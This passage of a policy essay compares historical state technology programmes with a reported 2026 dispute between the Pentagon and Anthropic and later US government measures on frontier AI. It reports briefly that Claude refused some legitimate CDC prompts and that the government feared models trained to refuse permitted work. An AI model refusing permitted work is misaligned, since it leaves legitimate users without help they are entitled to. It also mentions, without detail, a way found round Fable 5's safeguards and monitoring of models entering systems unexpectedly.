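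Roland and Shiman judge that the project did a good deal for Japan's computing infrastructure but failed to take Japan past the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. In 1983, however, Congress found the prospect of a Japanese lead alarming, and American researchers used it to ask for money. As with the German bomb, the United States began a large programme partly because it overestimated a rival. (Apollo is a counterexample, since the Soviet Union really was ahead in space in 1961.)

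### Strategic Computing

DARPA's answer to the Fifth Generation is the closest historical test of the idea that military planners would direct the design of AI. Roland and Shiman put its cost at slightly over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support. They never got full access to its files, but they interviewed participants and found many documents in former employees' garages and attics.

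DARPA's official plan, *Strategic computing*, promised "a new generation of machine-intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office. He pictured a pyramid with shared infrastructure at the bottom, such as networks and a service that made experimental chips for researchers. Above this came microelectronics, then computer architecture, then AI software. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI, and military uses would follow from whatever worked. Kahn thought research was too unpredictable to specify those uses in advance.

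DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to win support for the programme from Congress and the armed services, and he wanted products and dates. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for her work on chip design, rework Kahn's proposal to win that support. Her team reversed the pyramid's logic, so that in the final plan of October 1983 military applications set the requirements for AI, which set those for computers, which set those for chips. Kahn agreed under pressure to supply a timetable, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document. The Good Science Project attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to name specific products.

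There were three applications, each meant to appeal to one of the armed services, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* explains:

- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", software that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, revise plans and understand a pilot's spoken commands.
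- The Navy would get a battle management system to track its own and enemy forces, compare possible strikes and draft plans.

Planners worked backwards from these products to technical targets. The land vehicle needed an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. For vision, the vehicle needed a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as existing machines could. The computer also had to fit inside the vehicle and use less than a kilowatt of power.

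Politics among the armed services made the task harder. Kahn first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had simple controls and no obstacles or terrain. But the Navy already had secret research programmes in underwater navigation, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. It would have to recognise roads, trees, boulders and ditches. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, even wanted it to walk until colleagues persuaded him to use wheels.

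Kelly asked specialists in computer vision what they could realistically achieve and when. He thought their answers were too cautious and said he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The specialists objected strenuously and eventually got an easier schedule. They still thought it was too hard, although Kelly considered it too easy.

Under Cooper's method, demanding products were supposed to pull the research forward. But their designers needed to know what technology they would have, and the plan had no good answer to this. Products that used existing technology would do little for research, while designers who waited for breakthroughs could not know when these would come or what they would look like.

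The results were uneven. Roland and Shiman's account of the main parts comes to roughly this:

| Part of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, but a related research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University continued |
| Pilot's associate | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Naval battle management | Two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis for the Navy |
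| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Computer vision | Fell furthest short of its goals |
| Parallel computers | Working machines, hard to program for most tasks |

One of Strategic Computing's best results was DART, a program for planning military transport that DARPA added later. Its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War reportedly justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. By the late 1980s, DARPA had turned to high-performance computing, where progress was faster, and Strategic Computing ended almost unnoticed in June 1993.

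Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed to connect its parts. They think Cooper was right that planners can organise something like the Apollo spacecraft if the components exist or are within reach. In Strategic Computing, researchers still had to invent the components, and setting a timetable could not ensure that they would. Roland and Shiman write that "the program went where the technology allowed it to go".

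The management was also erratic. At least eight people or plans were meant to impose some order on the programme, and Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within months of one another in 1985. Budget cuts followed, and because Reagan protected his missile-defence programme, they fell more heavily on the rest of defence research. These disruptions make it hard to know how far Cooper's method was to blame.

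*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that the programme came too early. Later events partly support this. In 2004, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Five completed the course the following year, and the races helped start the modern self-driving car industry. The task was close to the earlier land vehicle's, so choosing a military application in advance could evidently work once computers and sensors were good enough. But DARPA had also changed its method. It set a course, offered a prize and let competitors find their own technical solutions.

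The naval system suggests another reason to be cautious about blaming military involvement. The Navy itself set the requirements for its headquarters system, whereas a DARPA manager set the land vehicle's milestones. Developers installed prototypes of the naval system near the operations room in Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data that the headquarters received, and experienced officers tried them out. Officers seem to have been most useful when they knew the job the software had to do and could tell whether it was doing that job. In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Salisbury (2020) treats the programme as a warning for military AI, which seems fair for its grander promises but less so for its planning software.

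Strategic Computing was also small compared with current private spending. The four largest American technology investors now spend about $2 billion a day, so the programme is little guide to what a state could achieve with Apollo-scale resources. It is better evidence about who designs a military AI programme. Civilian engineers at a military agency chose the applications, largely with funding in mind, and the results depended more on which research problems proved tractable than on the applications chosen.

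### How far the nuclear analogy goes

In February 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Critics have raised several objections, some of which have held up better than others.

Martin and Halina argue that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the Manhattan Project began in 1942. They knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode, and the project had to work out how to produce and assemble it. Everyone at the first test knew it had worked. AI researchers, by contrast, lacked a basic theory of intelligence and disagreed about what would count as AGI.

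Martin and Halina wrote their essay before large language models became the main route towards AGI. Companies now have a rough recipe, which is to add compute, so money and engineering would help more than they would have then. But nobody can estimate how much compute AGI needs, whereas physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed before they had enough to build one. There is also still no clear test for whether AGI has been achieved, which would matter a great deal to a Congress asked to fund the work until it was finished.

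Another of their objections no longer holds, because private companies have since found sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project's budget. They had noted that no government AI initiative came near that budget, and thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could find so much money for one project.

Chessen and Martell point out that the Manhattan Project had a single use, whereas AGI would have many. The government was also the bomb's only customer. AI companies make money by distributing models widely, which Gibbons contrasts in War on the Rocks with how carefully nuclear states keep every weapon in their custody. She adds that AI models should be protected similarly if they really pose an existential threat, but she doubts that this is possible. A government project could keep its best model locked up, but would then give up most of the model's economic value.

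A government would also face different politics in stopping or taking over AI development. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. With AI, it would be taking over what others had built. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, adds that private finance drives the AI race, and cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Unlike Roosevelt, a government today therefore has a strong reason to keep the AI boom going and a reason to hesitate before a takeover that might frighten investors.

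Defenders of the analogy focus more on how governments come to act than on the technology. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recalls that the American government was very slow at first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had drafted, warning Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Officials set up a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner infers that the state steps in once most of the relevant scientists believe something so dangerous is close.

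The timing partly fits his account. Roosevelt approved a faster research effort in October 1941, before Pearl Harbor, so the attack alone cannot explain the decision. But the United States was already rearming, and a world war had been going on for two years. Germany also had capable nuclear physicists, and its army learned from them that a bomb was possible in principle. In 1942 the army decided against an all-out effort because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. Scientific agreement that something is possible is therefore not enough, because officials also have to think it will arrive soon enough and be worth what they would have to give up for it.

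Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, defends a different part of the analogy. He finds that the bomb's makers knew the danger and gave reasons for continuing that are eerily similar to those of AI developers today. He considers it extremely likely that someone will build superintelligence if it is feasible. He may well be right, but his argument applies to company researchers as much as to government ones, so it is weak evidence that a state would lead.

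### What a handful of famous cases can support

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, so anyone who draws lessons only from them will tend to overestimate what large state programmes achieve. Less famous programmes include the Superconducting Super Collider, which Martin and Halina mention. Congress cancelled this particle accelerator in 1993, when its projected cost had reached about $12 billion.

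American energy research is perhaps a better comparison. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology over 35 years, more than it had spent on Apollo. President Carter called the energy problem the moral equivalent of war. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, part of this effort, was meant to back large projects that industry found too risky. It closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

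The Congressional Research Service traces the difference partly to goals and customers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and the government would use the results. Energy researchers had to find technologies that were cheap, clean and varied enough to reduce dependence on any one source, and that private buyers would want. AGI is somewhere in between. China could be seen as a threat like those of 1942 and 1961, but the goal is vague and most of the customers are private.

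The same distinction creates a difficulty for Chessen and Martell, who want an AGI programme modelled on Apollo. Their programme would spread AI through the economy, improve schools and health care, pay for neglected lines of research, make AI safer, build a national store of data, expand the electricity supply and avoid a dangerous race with China. Each of these aims may be worth pursuing, but together they resemble energy policy much more than a Moon landing.

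The five programmes can rule out some sweeping claims about a government AGI project, but they are too few to show how likely one is, especially as two of them aimed at the same bomb. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can spend billions in secret on an unproven weapon, so an AGI project is not impossible in principle. Apollo shows that a state can race a rival without putting soldiers in charge. The Army left most of the physics to the physicists even at Los Alamos, where it controlled the money, access to the site and eventually the weapon.

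## Who sets the terms when armed forces use commercial AI

The state started Strategic Computing and the bomb project itself. Today the US military is mostly a customer of companies that build general-purpose models for everyone, and a customer can influence a product in several ways:

- **Research goals and training:** what abilities a company tries to give its models, which architecture and data it uses, and what it trains the models to refuse.
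- **Special versions:** models adapted for secret networks or military work.
- **Usage limits:** what the contract allows the customer to do with a model.
- **Access and timing:** who gets a model, and when.

Military planners would need the first kind of influence to direct the design of AGI. The other three can matter a great deal in a war while leaving the company in control of the technology. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made public an unusual amount of detail about these kinds of influence.

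### The dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Like the parties, she calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, a secondary name it has used since September 2025.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. That June, the company said it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Defense Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

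By then the department was already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

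The policy for Claude Gov always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department did with the model.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

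Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used Claude that January in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that Lin's order does not name. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already assured the department that the company had no objection.

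Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

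Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. The second threat was less like state control of design than it sounds. The limits were only in the contract, so an order to lift them would have changed the terms of sale but not the model.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

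### The reasons on each side

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not cover. A manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's reliability, but the claim about surveillance is largely a political judgement, and knowing how models work gives a company less authority there. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

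The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reports. If so, the limits would barely have restricted it, and the quarrel was mainly about who decides. Michael's most practical complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

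The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It concludes that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. When Lin first blocked the designation in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

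### Two courts

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A provision on military procurement that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
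| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Effect | Struck down the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | Lets the department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department |

In her August ruling, Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found little support for the official risk assessment, a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model once the department has it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no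 riskier than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, and declined to intervene. (The United States was then fighting Iran, and still using Claude to do it.)

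Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning in September. Because Anthropic admitted that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model from doing certain things, the majority reasoned that the department could reasonably fear the company might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the law before it did not require a bad motive.

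The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it, but it decides how the next one will behave. The government had encountered this in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other suppliers to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. Still, the episode shows that a developer's choices can unintentionally obstruct a legitimate user.

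Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

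Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's order. He may have meant the commercial policy, which is stricter than the military one and presumably covers contractors who buy Claude as ordinary customers.

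Anthropic claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but this has hardly crippled the company. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Civilian agencies are also buying Claude again. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a 27 October agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on usage.

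### What the department did next

The department replaced Anthropic with other suppliers. It already had contracts of up to $200 million each with three other AI companies, and by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate that about 90% of classified work had moved by early September. All the work on Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that helps commanders analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier.

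Michael said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that frontier models were fairly interchangeable for most of this work. Michael also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often. That is sensible reasoning for a buyer, but a planner directing a system's design would find it much harder to switch developers in half a year.

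The second kind of influence goes beyond Claude Gov, since GenAI.mil also offers "military-tuned" versions of ChatGPT and Grok. These versions seem to be less useful than what civilians have. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one frustrated user's account, so it is only weak evidence that the military is not setting the direction of the technology.

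The terms that rivals accepted are less clear. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* recounts a public question-and-answer session with OpenAI's leaders soon after the break. Someone asked Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the department access to an AGI. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy." Phillip Torrone, a technology executive, thought OpenAI had obtained the same two limits in different words, but Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. Nobody can tell which view is right without reading the contracts.

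### Mythos and the National Security Agency

The government treated Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong cyber abilities, quite differently. Anthropic briefed senior officials before announcing the model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Around that time, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is itself part of the Department of War.

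According to The Cairo Review, there were reports in early June that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. The agency's work is secret and these reports remain unconfirmed. Michael explained in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities.

If the reports are right, part of the department wanted one of Anthropic's models enough to disregard the official risk. But nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA asked Anthropic to develop those abilities.

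The government had more influence over release. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, and lifted them on 30 June. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though they gave no details, and Anthropic thought the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm. In The Cairo Review's account, intelligence agencies, the White House, cloud providers and AI companies seem to have improvised the decision together. Holding up a finished model for 18 days shows real power over distribution, but military planners don't appear to have led the use of that power.

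### From customer to designer

None of these episodes shows an officer choosing an architecture, a training method or a research goal. DARPA's managers set technical targets in Strategic Computing, whereas the department's demand in 2026 was about how it could use an existing model.

However, companies depend on the state for much more than sales. The Cairo Review lists chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets. An official who controls these things may not have to write any specifications, because a company that needs chips or permits will try to work out what the official wants.

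Usage limits are also harder to separate from training than they seem. A model that declines a request usually does so because its developer trained it to, so a customer that insists on every lawful use will eventually want the company to train some of those refusals away. Hegseth's January order already requires every supplier to allow all lawful uses, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted a supplier's built-in restrictions as grounds for excluding it. A company hoping for military work could reasonably take both into account before it trains its next model, even if no military official has raised the subject.

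Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in portraying the ruling as dramatic, but the officials' concern extends well beyond AI.

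How much pressure the state can apply depends on what it threatens to take away. The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year, a little over 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2025, and the company could afford to lose it. Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company. Google supplies AI to the Pentagon, and Anthropic relies on chips designed by Google and on its rent guarantees. Read literally, the ban would have made Google choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A company facing the loss of its computing power might well train whatever model the government wanted.

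Lin struck down that ban, and the D.C. Circuit upheld only the narrower exclusion. The reply therefore depends largely on how the courts rule, or on whether officials can find a lawful way to apply the same pressure through permits or chips.

Even then, a government would probably influence what models refuse to do long before it influenced their architecture. Any officer can see that a model has refused an order, but very few could tell a research team how to make the next model more capable, and a government that tried might end up with a worse one. The most likely intermediate step is for a state to pay for models built to its own specification and trained separately from the commercial ones.

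### What secrecy hides

A project of that kind could already exist without outsiders knowing. The contracts are mostly secret, and so are the details of how companies tune models for military use. Even Anthropic could not see the department's prompts.

The public knows the terms of Claude Gov largely because Anthropic sued. A company that agreed to everything would have left no court record, so the evidence comes disproportionately from the one supplier that refused. If another developer has let the military shape its training, this kind of evidence would not show it.

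A modest secret programme to adapt an existing model would be easiest to hide, because it would need few people and little computing power. A secret training run at the frontier would tie up a large part of a company's chips for months, and its customers, investors and cloud providers would have a fair chance of noticing. Military influence on the general models that companies sell to everyone would be even harder to hide completely, because anyone can test how those models behave. We can therefore learn a fair amount about the main commercial models from the lack of evidence, but very little about special versions.

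## What the US government has done since 2024

Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the USCC recommended in November 2024. The government has acted mostly through presidential orders, export controls and voluntary agreements with companies. Its first step came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. According to The Cairo Review, Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters.

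### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan aimed for American dominance in AI but did not set a goal of building AGI. Most of its recommendations would help private companies, for example through lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and support for exports. The plan also recommended that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud providers for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. That would be operational integration, the third rung of the ladder of state control, though only while the emergency lasted.

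In November 2025, Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy must connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, train AI models on the data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. It must also choose at least 20 problems to work on in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. AI companies are partners in the project.

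The order came without a budget. The department's first round of funding, in December 2025, was a little over $320 million. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would spend nearly 400 times that amount in a year.

AGI is not among the Genesis Mission's goals, though the mission has some relevance to it, because an agent that planned and ran its own experiments would have some of the abilities people expect of AGI. The mission's many aims make it look more like American energy research after 1973 than like the Manhattan Project.

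### Early access to new models

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led the administration to take an interest in models before their release. The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order. One of the few changes shortened the time the government could have a model before other outsiders got it. The signed order allows 30 days. The draft had allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

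The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Executive Order 14409, as it is numbered, sets up this procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
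3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order says it does not authorise a compulsory licence. According to Just Security, the order invokes no law that could support one, and courts would probably have stopped an attempt without such a law.

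The NSA, a military agency, decides which models qualify, but it judges only their cyber abilities. A model that could do AI research on its own but was poor at hacking might not qualify, though a programme to acquire AGI would probably include it.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere, including in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the response of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent rules for using that power.

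The order was so effective partly because of this practical problem. A company that verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. It would still have lost its foreign customers, so the threat of such an order would remain serious, but the government could no longer use one to shut down a service entirely.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested within days that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. On 26 June, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the government had asked for the limited release, which he called "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the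 administration had approved a broad release.

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly also needed government approval for the lists of organisations that received their strongest cyber models early. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays this from a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The White House describes participation in the programme, called Gold Eagle, as voluntary.

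The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its argument is persuasive for GPT-5.6, because a company that expects to need approval behaves much as it would under a licensing law. The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker, consisting of two releases, both of which the government cleared in under three weeks, and an anonymous account of the partner lists.

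Secrecy makes it hard to know more. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in early August but had not published it by mid-October. In the think tank's article, Conner also warned that a president could secretly use early access to favour one political party or company. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a reasonable compromise in which the tests stay classified but a threshold of computing power or capability is made public, so that developers know whether they face review.

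### The debate about public stakes

In June, politicians also discussed government part-ownership of AI companies. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would vote those shares, send representatives to the boards and pay dividends to citizens. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

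David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, objected that nationalising AI would speed up the merging of corporations and government. But the idea had some precedent. The Cato Institute estimates that the administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

Holding half the voting shares would bring the government close to owning a company. A small stake might give it a claim on profits but very little control. The government might also end up rescuing a company financially, since OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Sanders and Trump both talked about sharing the gains from AI, but neither proposed that the state direct research towards AGI. The government appears not to have taken a stake in any leading AI developer by early December.

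### The Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of several AI companies at the White House, including Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the main commitments are that each company will set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, have an independent committee oversee that team, and work with independent auditors.

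Trump called the Accord morally binding. As publicly described, it calls for companies to report mainly to their own auditors and boards, so it isn't clear that the government gains even the visibility of the first rung. That could change, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the government also renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, websites and other documents that are not statutes. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old term. In government usage, "Super Intelligence" therefore covers ordinary AI and does not mean a system far more capable than people.

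In November the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the office is training a frontier model. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve decisive military superiority in every domain, language that resembles Aschenbrenner's scenario. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes continue unchanged. They include large software projects such as Maven and a military data platform, for which the department gave Accenture an $821 million order in July.

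### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The name again refers to AI in general. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

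Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* relays The Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. The Force is to examine the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's proper role. The report is due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

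Clayton, who leads the Force, told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high", so he clearly thinks in terms of a race. But the Force's reported charter calls for a study and does not provide for a laboratory or training run. The Force's membership may matter more than its charter, because in October Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that would not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies had good reason to believe him after what had happened to Fable 5.

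The Force has dealt more gently with the Accord's signatories. They met on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

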